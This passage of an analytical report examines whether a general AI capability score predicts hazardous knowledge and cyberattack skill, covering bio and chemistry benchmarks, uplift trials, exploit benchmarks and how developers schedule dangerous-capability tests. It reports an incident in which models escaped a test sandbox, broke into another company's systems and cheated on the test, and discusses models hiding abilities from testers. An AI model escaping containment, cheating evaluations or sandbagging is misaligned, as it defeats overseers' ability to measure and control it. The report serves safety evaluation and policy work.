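These experiments show that the high correlations depend on how developers have trained their models so far. Most have let models learn whatever is in their data, so models that learn more in general also learn more about weapons. The factor is a reasonable guide to a model's hazardous knowledge if its developer made no special effort to limit that knowledge, but we can't tell from the factor whether the developer did. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies mention filtering harmful content,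 but none explains precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Low scores in recent model reports

If filtering were already having a large effect, some new models should score far lower on hazardous knowledge than others with the same general capability. The clearest gap is in chemistry, where Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's questions and GLM-5.2, which Reflection AI considers comparable overall, scored 77.5%.

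Deliberate removal of hazardous knowledge doesn't seem to explain Beam's chemistry score. Reflection AI filtered out duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and describes filters aimed at particular harms as future work. Beam also came first on the pathogen test, which would be odd if its hazardous knowledge had been removed. It may have learned less chemistry. The format could matter too, because the test compared the probabilities that models assigned to the letters A to D without letting them reason first. Models that rely heavily on reasoning may lose more points in this format.

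According to Amazon's report, Nova 2.0 Lite scores within the normal range for leading models on tests of hazardous knowledge. So neither report describes a capable general model whose developer has clearly removed this knowledge. The evidence that it can be removed still comes mainly from small research models.

### From answering questions to laboratory work

Even a perfect forecast of these scores would leave out much of what makes a weapon hard to build. The builder has to obtain materials, handle them correctly and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. Some of this work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by practising and find hard to write down.

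Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Novices with access to models from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, though they got somewhat further in the intermediate steps. Another study found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The studies used different tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much less AI helps novices in the laboratory than at a computer.

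The UK AI Security Institute found a large benefit from AI for written work too. People without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have. The institute also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Motivation may partly explain this last result, since more determined participants may also have asked more questions.

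A small trial suggests that novices can fail to get an expert-level plan from a model with expert-level test scores. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan laboratory work on a dangerous virus, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3. Both models had scored about twice Reflection AI's expert reference level on the pathogen test. Yet nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero on their plans. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The trial is far too small to rank the models, and Beam's more frequent refusals may have affected the result.

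The gap could narrow as machines take over more of the physical work. Liu and colleagues had o4-mini-high write code for a laboratory robot, while a human assistant loaded the code and passed on error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The procedure was routine and used a commercial kit, so it is only a small part of what a difficult project would require. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that people have overestimated the importance of tacit knowledge. If that is right, forecasts of written and digital tasks will become a better guide to real ability than the 153-person trial implies.

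### Models that never enter the table

Some of the AI systems most relevant to biology have no score on the general capability factor, because they can't take the benchmarks used to calculate it. Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2, for example, trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. It can generate new sequences, but it can't answer MMLU questions or solve mathematics problems.

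These models can still do things that matter for biosecurity. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. According to Chan and colleagues, one survey found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools. It examined 57 advanced ones in detail and classified some as potentially dangerous, and 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open-source. A forecaster who followed only the leading language models would miss these biological tools.

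Developers of design models also filter training data, which *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls the safeguard of choice for such models. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. The protection is limited, since further training on data from 110 human viruses gave Evo 2 a modest ability to recognise which variants of the COVID-19 virus evade immunity.

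A forecaster could use tests on DNA and proteins to build a separate scale for design models. But general models and design models are increasingly used together. Claude has designed new proteins on its own, and experiments confirmed that they bind to their targets. Like better agent software, a better design tool can let a general model do more without changing its capability factor.

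## Predicting performance on cyberattack tasks

Cybersecurity is the best-documented case of a hazardous skill that has its own scale in addition to the general capability scale. Epoch AI maintains a separate index of cyber capability, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Both records cover April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so strong in computer security that the company released it only to selected partners.

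### How the cyber index works

The general index uses almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could get much better at attacking computers without scoring any higher on it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore combined published scores on about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one number per model.

The method adapts the equation behind the general index, score = σ(α(C − D)). To make a mathematics index, for example, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's slope α and difficulty D from the general fit and re-estimates the model's capability C from its mathematics scores alone. The general fit has no α or D for the cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI first refits the whole index with them added, then estimates C from those benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the current version, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks.

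A model with a cyber score of 165 and a general score of 160 does better on cyber tests than its general level would suggest. The method scales cyber scores to rise at the same overall pace as general scores, so comparing the two can show a sudden jump by one model but not whether cyber skills have improved faster than other skills over several years.

Most of the benchmarks measure one part of an attack. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a weakness in a program, and then develop an exploit, which uses the weakness to make the program do something it shouldn't. The benchmarks mainly test the second step, often by giving the model a description of a known weakness. A few use cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an agent has to carry out a chain of steps. Only one benchmark focuses explicitly on defence. These tasks are much closer to real attacks than WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity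 questions.

Combining the scores required some judgement. Some benchmarks give the model one attempt at each task, while others allow eight or 16. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, but its makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the weaknesses could lead to a full exploit, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17% of the total but 27% of those that are probably solvable. Epoch AI reports that changing the maximum barely affects its results, as long as it is at least 50%.

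### The size of the jump

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to cyber scores since early 2025 and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval from one to five. If the cyber index rises by 14 points a year, as the general index does, a seven-month lead is about eight points.

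Much of the improvement comes from four sets of tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench, which uses programs that control cryptocurrency. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15 ExploitGym tasks and Mythos Preview solved 157, although the two models came out only two months apart. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of 41 weaknesses, and no other model reached that level on any of them in the standard setup.

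The same two Claude models score much closer together on CyberGym, an older benchmark, where Anthropic reports 67% and 83%. CyberGym is nearly saturated, while Opus 4.6 scored below 2% on ExploitGym and was still on the flat start of that benchmark's curve. A forecaster could hardly have predicted the tenfold increase from that score. Nobody could have tried in advance, because ExploitGym and ExploitBench became available only after Anthropic had announced the newer model.

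Saturation also caused a public argument about whether there had been a jump. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, but scores on many of these were close to the maximum. One was Cybench, for which the January 2026 forecasts already looked too low. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran.

The name "Mythos Preview" also covered two versions. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a snapshot of the unfinished model, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on the cyber index. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that even this version was a step up from earlier models. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

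The index covers the search for vulnerabilities poorly because Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for it. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities offer indirect evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, these disclosures were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mantell and Stewart put the June figure at around 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

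But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much usage. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

### Whether the general score would have predicted it

Epoch AI's general index doesn't include Mythos Preview because too few of the model's benchmark scores are public. The closest substitute is Anthropic's version of the index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. On this index, too, Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. Anthropic later put it 5.8 points above a straight line through its earlier leading models. That line rises 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead.

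| Model | Scale | Distance from the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 months ahead (3 to 13) |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's general index | 5 months ahead |
| GPT-5.5 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 3 months ahead (1 to 5) |
| GPT-5.5 | Epoch AI's general index | 1 month behind |

The table makes the two Mythos results look more alike than they probably are. Anthropic's line runs through its own models, which were somewhat behind the best in the industry. On Epoch AI's general index, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February, about two points below the trend for record-setting models. Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's scale. If a point means about the same on both scales, Mythos Preview would have scored about 163 on Epoch's index in early April, about three months ahead of the industry trend, which was then at 159.5.

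Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 on the general index provides a rough check on this estimate. Anthropic released the model in June, on the same day as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. A model with that score in early April would have been two and a half months ahead of the trend.

Someone who knew Mythos Preview's general score would have expected an unusually strong cyber model, but probably not one seven months ahead. This is uncertain, because a lead of three months is just inside the interval for the cyber index. Before April, forecasters knew only the trend in general capability, and from that they would not have predicted any of the jump.

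GPT-5.5 is the more direct comparison because Epoch AI measured it on both the general and cybersecurity scales. Its general score was 158.7, slightly below the trend of 160.1, so it would not have indicated that the model was ahead in cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version, scored 161.7, about one month ahead of the general trend. The cybersecurity score was further ahead of its trend than either general score.

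Anthropic is cautious about its general result because the index depends on which benchmarks go into it, and few were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. If some of Anthropic's internal benchmarks test cybersecurity, the general and cyber results also overlap.

The change in the rate of progress is even less certain than the jump. Anthropic split its trend at three different dates, and progress after the split was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* attributes this range to the choice of date. The rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the split is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Claude Opus 4.6, but the period after the later split covers only two months and two models. The article describes Mythos Preview as a likely outlier, and Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back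 near the earlier trend line.

### The length of cyber tasks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is a better record of the long-term trend, which Epoch AI's cyber index can't show. It estimates time horizons much as METR does for software, but for cyber tasks and with a stricter standard of 80% success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it should succeed on 80% of cyber tasks that take a human expert that long.

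In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. AISI regards this as an acceleration, though the older estimate relied on even fewer models. Leaving out any single model still puts the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

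Other measures agree fairly well with the February estimate. AISI calculates from METR's data that the software horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate cyber series by the firm Lyptus Research, with a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 and every 9.8 months since 2019. At five points per doubling, the general index implies a doubling every 4.3 months. Until early 2026, then, a forecaster could have used general capability to estimate the growth of cyber horizons fairly accurately.

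Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. Doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon would reach about 40 minutes in early April 2026 and eight hours in August 2027. Yet Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. Six tasks are too few to estimate a precise horizon, and AISI has human timings for only some of them, but both models are very far above the trend.

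The record score on the general index also rose quickly over the months when AISI's cyber results departed from their trend, but it stayed close to its own trend. It went from 156.2 in early February to 161.7 in late April, a yearly rate of about 26 points. The first value was about one point below the long-run trend line and the second was less than two points above it, both within the usual scatter.

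AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't tell how long a task must be before the models begin to fail. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. The limit understates what models can do, probably more so for recent ones, which benefit most from larger token budgets. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

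The institute's two cyber ranges allow up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed the first, a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. That difference could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview also completed the second range three times, which no model had done before. If GPT-5.5's true success rate there were also 30%, it would fail all ten of its attempts only about 3% of the time. Neither range has active defences, so the results don't apply directly to a well-protected network.

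### General gains or targeted training

The cyber scores could have risen because models became better at coding and working independently, or because developers trained them for security work. General trends help forecasters anticipate only the improvement in general skills, since security training depends on a company's decisions.

Anthropic supports the first explanation for Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model to have these skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities. Anthropic credits human research for the gains it can identify on its general index, but keeps the details secret.

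OpenAI has described both routes. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reported that general progress in the company's models had also led to jumps in cyber capability. Two months later, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presented the first model that OpenAI had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, and the first it classed as having "High" cyber capability under its safety framework.

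OpenAI's own scores give a rough idea of how much the targeted training helped. The last column of the table shows the gains in logits.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% | 0.52 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64.0% | 77.3% | 0.65 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 38.2% | 64.7% | 1.09 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 56.4% | 56.8% | 0.02 |

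If the security training had been the main cause, the cyber score should have risen more than the others, but it rose less than two of the three. The comparison is imperfect because benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with capability, and because these challenges may not test the skill OpenAI trained. Still, the cyber gain looks like part of a broader improvement in agentic work.

Mythos Preview was further ahead in cybersecurity than in general, but that doesn't necessarily mean it had special training. Cyber tasks depend heavily on coding and on long stretches of independent work, so a model that is especially good at those will do better on cyber tasks than its general score predicts, even without security training. Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, scored three points higher on Epoch AI's software engineering index than on the general one. A similar strength in Mythos Preview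 would account for about two and a half months, more than half of the estimated gap between its general and cyber results.

Anthropic's statement also leaves some room for targeted security training as an explanation. A developer can train a model to find and fix bugs without calling it security training, and outsiders can't inspect the data. The strongest test would be to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without security material, as researchers have done with biology. Neither company's statement includes such a comparison. On the available evidence, general gains in coding and autonomy probably explain most of the jump, with targeted training adding an unknown amount at OpenAI.

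### Results for later models

Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5, released in June, only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks, though far better than Claude Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks from start to finish, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. The two Mythos releases were only two months apart, but these scores look more like one large step in April followed by ordinary progress than the start of a much faster trend.

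Developers are also making specialised versions of their models. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that one such version beat the newer Anthropic model on one test. GPT-5.5-Cyber may have scored higher because it refuses fewer requests rather than because it is more skilled. Either way, the general score of ordinary GPT-5.5 would be a poor guide to its performance. Epoch AI itself warns that highly specialised models can get low general scores despite being very capable in their own field.

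GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, was a smaller surprise. AISI found it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow cyber tasks, although its general score was three points lower (152 against 155). A forecast from the general index would have underestimated its performance on these tasks by about two and a half months of progress.

General and cyber capability rose together again with GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a sharp increase in cyber capability over GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and its successful runs cost substantially less. Its general score was also higher, at 166 against 161, so a forecaster who knew both scores would have expected a clear improvement.

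GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which had clearly separated the leading models only a few months earlier. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, its score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new version may be harder, but the model may also have remembered some of the old vulnerabilities from its training data. Several benchmarks in the cyber index use known vulnerabilities, so memory could inflate the index too.

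Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole jump in April. Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 12 cryptocurrency programs whose weaknesses became public only after the models' training data ended. It was the only model they tested that exploited all 12.

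## Whether one factor can replace dedicated tests

A dedicated test measures one dangerous skill directly, for instance by having a model attack a simulated company network. These tests are slow and expensive, so developers and governments would save a lot of work if a general capability score could replace them. Among existing models, scores on WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge follow PC-1 closely. But Claude Mythos Preview was probably further ahead in cybersecurity than in general capability, and researchers have removed hazardous knowledge from small models with little loss of general ability.

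How much these exceptions matter depends on what people use the score for. A developer could use it to decide when to run dedicated tests, to estimate an unmeasured test result, or to declare a model safe without testing it. The developer loses some time if a wrong score leads to an unnecessary test, but a dangerous model could reach the public if it leads the developer to skip one.

### The case for a general score

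The main advantage of using one factor is that it takes less time and labor. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* needs only four benchmark results to place a model on its scale, while dedicated assessments can take months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

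Forecasters can project next year's best general score now, whereas a dedicated test can't be run until at least an unfinished version of the model exists. A general score also stays useful longer than single tests such as ExploitBench.

Testing a model for dangerous skills can itself be dangerous, and is much riskier than asking it mathematics questions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

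Dedicated tests also cover only the dangers that people have thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A large rise in general capability is a good reason to look for new dangers, even where no test for them exists.

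A general capability score can also help check dedicated tests. Stelling and colleagues mention the worry that a model might hide a dangerous ability from its testers. If a model does much worse on a test of dangerous abilities than its general score predicts, it may be hiding what it can do, refusing to answer, or lacking the knowledge. Testers who saw only the low score might assume the model lacked the knowledge.

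### What a correlation of 0.875 leaves out

Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. PC-1 and WMDP's biology questions correlated at 0.875, so they are about as closely related as two exams in the same school subject.

Even so, a correlation of 0.875 leaves 23% of the variance unexplained, because 0.875 squared is 0.77. The typical prediction error is the square root of that unexplained share, or 0.48 standard deviations of the models' scores. If scores on the hazardous test have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a prediction from the factor will typically be wrong by 7.3 points. This calculation assumes that scores on the hazardous test follow a straight line when plotted against the factor, and that models scatter equally widely around that line at every level of ability. It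 also treats Ren and colleagues' rank correlation as an ordinary one.

The correlation is much lower among models of similar ability. Let u be the spread in general ability among the leading models, divided by the spread among all models. If the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation r becomes

r′ = r·u / √(r²u² + 1 − r²)

With r = 0.875 and u = 1/3, the top of the fraction is 0.29 and the bottom is 0.57, so the correlation falls to about 0.52. The last column of the table shows the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher general score also has the higher hazardous score. This assumes both scores follow bell curves.

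| Spread of leading models relative to all models | Correlation | Variance explained | Higher general score means higher hazardous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.88 | 77% | 84% |
| A half | 0.67 | 45% | 73% |
| A third | 0.52 | 27% | 67% |
| An eighth | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

A third may be an overestimate. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are within five points of one another, while GPT-4 is 40 points below the best of them. The strongest models were also close together in the 2024 data. Ren and colleagues list capability scores from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, but second-placed Llama-3 70B is only 0.27 below Mixtral.

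A developer with one new leading model already knows that the model is near the top, so it could guess the average hazardous score of the leading models. In the example with a spread of a third, that guess would have a typical error of 8.5 points. Using the factor as well lowers the error only to 7.3 points. The real error is probably larger, because a record-setting model lies at or beyond the edge of the data used to fit the line.

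The factor is much more useful for questions about many models at once. If a researcher predicts the average hazardous score of 50 models and the errors for individual models are independent, those errors largely cancel, and the typical error in the average falls to about one point. Averaging doesn't help with a decision about whether to release one model.

### Deciding when to run the tests

Scheduling tests is the easiest use of the factor to defend, because the developer can allow for prediction errors by testing early. Suppose a model that scores above 70% on a test of hazardous capabilities would need stronger safeguards. With a typical error of 7.3 points, a model predicted to score 58% has about a 5% chance of scoring above 70%. To keep the chance of missing such a model to 5%, the developer would need to start testing once the prediction reaches 58%. Keeping it to 1% would mean starting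 at 53%.

Judging by the cyber results, such a margin might have to be about five points on the general index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend, but a forecast from its general score would probably have put it only three months ahead. The four-month difference equals about five points. A developer who had set the level for starting cyber tests five points lower would have been ready for a surprise of that size, but would also have run some tests that found nothing.

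A rule that uses the general score to decide which models need dedicated tests fails for models without a score, such as those trained only on DNA. Developers therefore need a second rule based on what a model is for. For example, they could test any model trained on biological sequences or specialised for security work, whatever its general score.

### Estimating a score that nobody has measured

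An estimate from the general factor can fill gaps in a table or help a research group decide which of 50 models to test first. The error matters less for these uses, provided that the estimate comes with a range and nobody mistakes it for a measurement. But the estimate is read from a curve fitted to other models' results on the test for the hazardous capability, so some models still have to be tested. The factor can therefore reduce the number of dedicated tests but can't replace them all.

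For a model with published weights, the estimate should come from scores without refusals, because users can train the model to stop refusing.

When most models still score close to zero on a new test, estimates from the general factor are so fragile that a developer would learn more from a few hours of testing than from fitting the data more carefully.

### Declaring a model safe without testing it

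If missing a dangerous model would be a thousand times as bad as running an unnecessary test, a developer should skip the test only when the chance of danger is below one in a thousand. With the same typical error of 7.3 points and the same 70% line, the model's predicted score would have to be below about 48%. Few leading models would have a predicted score that low on a test where such models were already close to the line.

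Even this margin relies on errors following a bell curve, and a specialised model's error won't fit that curve. Suppose a model's general score predicts 45% on a cyber test, but the model would score 80% because its developer trained it heavily on security work. The factor would make it look safe by a wide margin. This underestimate is the dangerous kind of error, because a developer who trusts the factor won't run the test that would reveal it. Developers already sell specialised versions, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, and outsiders can specialise a model if they have its weights.

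The factor makes the opposite error, predicting too much skill, when a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a model. The developer then runs a test that finds little, or adds safeguards that block harmless biology questions. This wastes money and annoys users, but it doesn't give them a dangerous model. The high prediction may also be a useful warning, since filtered models could still answer questions when researchers gave them the missing text.

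Claude Opus 5 seems to be a real example of this opposite error. *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the model's documentation, describes it as comparable to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on many evaluations and sometimes ahead of them. But it was weaker at cyberattacks and hazardous biology, partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, but Mythos 5.1 is newer, so the training choice may not explain the whole difference.

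Any test score is only part of a judgement about safety. CSIS argues that testers should ask how much closer a model brings a particular person or organisation to causing a particular harm. A model that helps design an experiment may be of little use to a novice without a laboratory but very useful to a team that already has one. The model's general score and its score on a test of biological knowledge would be the same in both cases.

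Relying on the factor instead of a dedicated test is most justified when a general-purpose model is far weaker than models that have already passed the test and its developer can rule out special training. Even then, a short test would take little effort and would help catch a wrong forecast.

### How Anthropic has used a capability index

Anthropic used its version of the index, the AECI, in the risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview to assess whether AI was speeding up AI research enough to start a dangerous feedback loop, in which better models help build still better ones. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, reports that when the trend is split at Claude Sonnet 4.5, its slope doubles from 14.8 points a year before the split to 29.6 after it.

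The index's rising slope prompted Anthropic to look for an explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the company attributed the rise to research done by people, based on interviews with its staff. Anthropic still ran separate cyber tests and described them at length. The index would also have been a poor replacement for a test of research ability. A rising slope reflects the people and tools that built the newest model, so it is little evidence of how much that model will speed up the next one.

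For later models, Anthropic has used comparisons of overall capability as a starting point. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 places the model below the company's most capable ones, but Anthropic still tested it for several risks. It rated the model's alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic would have missed this increase if it had exempted every model weaker than its best from testing.

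Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies more on such a comparison. It argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. But it also reports that Opus 5 shows no new worrying tendencies, which Anthropic could know only by examining the model itself. Comparing overall capability reduced how much new argument Anthropic needed, but it did not replace the tests.

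#### When general progress is itself the danger sign

In July 2026, Anthropic's policy gave the rate of general progress a more direct role. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation of that research must be a plausible cause. The first condition is about general progress, so the index measures it directly rather than substituting for another test. The index can't settle the second condition, because a trend in scores doesn't show whether people or AI did the research.

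The first assessments were close to the limit. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the effect below a doubling, though SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

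In November, METR, which had read the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous report, from February, finding that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. An index at least doesn't depend on employees' impressions of their own productivity.

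### What METR concluded from the index

Bot Mutiny also gives METR's own estimate that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

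These ranges are too wide to tell whether progress had doubled. Before the change, Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year, so growing at 1.9 times that rate instead of twice that rate would make a difference of only 1.5 points after a year. On Epoch AI's similar scale, Claude Fable 5's score alone is uncertain by about three points in either direction.

The estimate also depends on which models are in the data. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the data included recent models that Anthropic had used only internally. Outsiders with access only to released models would therefore have seen a smaller change. This is a serious limitation if governments want to use a public index to decide when to inspect a company.

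The cause is harder to establish than the rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains the index data differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's trend changed only in late 2025. Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from training models to reason, but a year later. If so, the index would have accelerated about as much even if AI had contributed little to the research.

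METR did not regard the index as sufficient, even for a threshold about general progress. It also had other evidence, but the public can't check most of it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

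METR has also kept running its own tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research and concluded that these skills are becoming harder to measure. This difficulty makes a general index more appealing, but the AECI has a similar problem because many of its benchmarks are close to saturation.

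### General scores in law

The EU already uses a single number, training compute rather than a benchmark score, to decide which developers face stricter rules. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. The compute figure determines which developers have to do this work, but it doesn't replace the safety framework.

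Regulators could require less testing for a model that scores no higher than one already judged safe. The scores would have to come from benchmarks for each danger in question, because a model with extra cybersecurity training could score the same as its harmless predecessor on general benchmarks.

Developers' own frameworks can also have legal force, because California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish them and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Yet all 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A rule such as "run the full cyber tests when the index reaches 165" would be much easier to enforce than a promise to test "as appropriate", but it would still need a margin for error and a separate rule for specialised models.

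### Several factors, domain indices and short tests

Using several factors, as Ruan and colleagues did, can predict the performance of existing models better than a single score does. It helps less with future models, because forecasters have no good trend for the factors after the first.

Using several factors can also introduce a hidden assumption. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, compare theories of what a test score reveals about ability. If the kind of statistical model behind Epoch AI's index is extended to several abilities, it assumes that a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose the chance of success on a task is σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2), where θ₁ is planning ability and θ₂ is laboratory knowledge. An AI model with 4 in planning and −1 in laboratory knowledge would succeed 73% of the time.

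Another theory treats skills as things a test-taker either has or lacks, and a task may require all of them. A model that lacks the laboratory knowledge a task requires can then succeed only by luck, perhaps 5% of the time, however well it plans. Many dangerous projects probably fit this theory better, so a smooth curve based on a few factors could overestimate how well a model missing one skill would do.

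Domain indices deal with specialisation more directly, and a model can have a cyber index even if it has no general score. Epoch AI calculates a domain index only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain. People have to build those benchmarks and replace them as models improve. A domain index summarises dedicated tests and makes their results easier to compare over time, but it depends on people continuing to run them.

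Instead of running a full dedicated test, a developer can combine the general factor with a short one. Suppose the factor predicts that a model will score 60% on a long test of hazardous capabilities, with a typical error of 7.3 points. The developer then gives the model 50 questions chosen at random from that test. At a score near 60%, chance alone produces a typical error of about 6.9 points. If the two errors are independent, averaging the two estimates, weighted by their precision, lowers the typical error to 5.0 points. With 200 questions, it would be 3.1 points.

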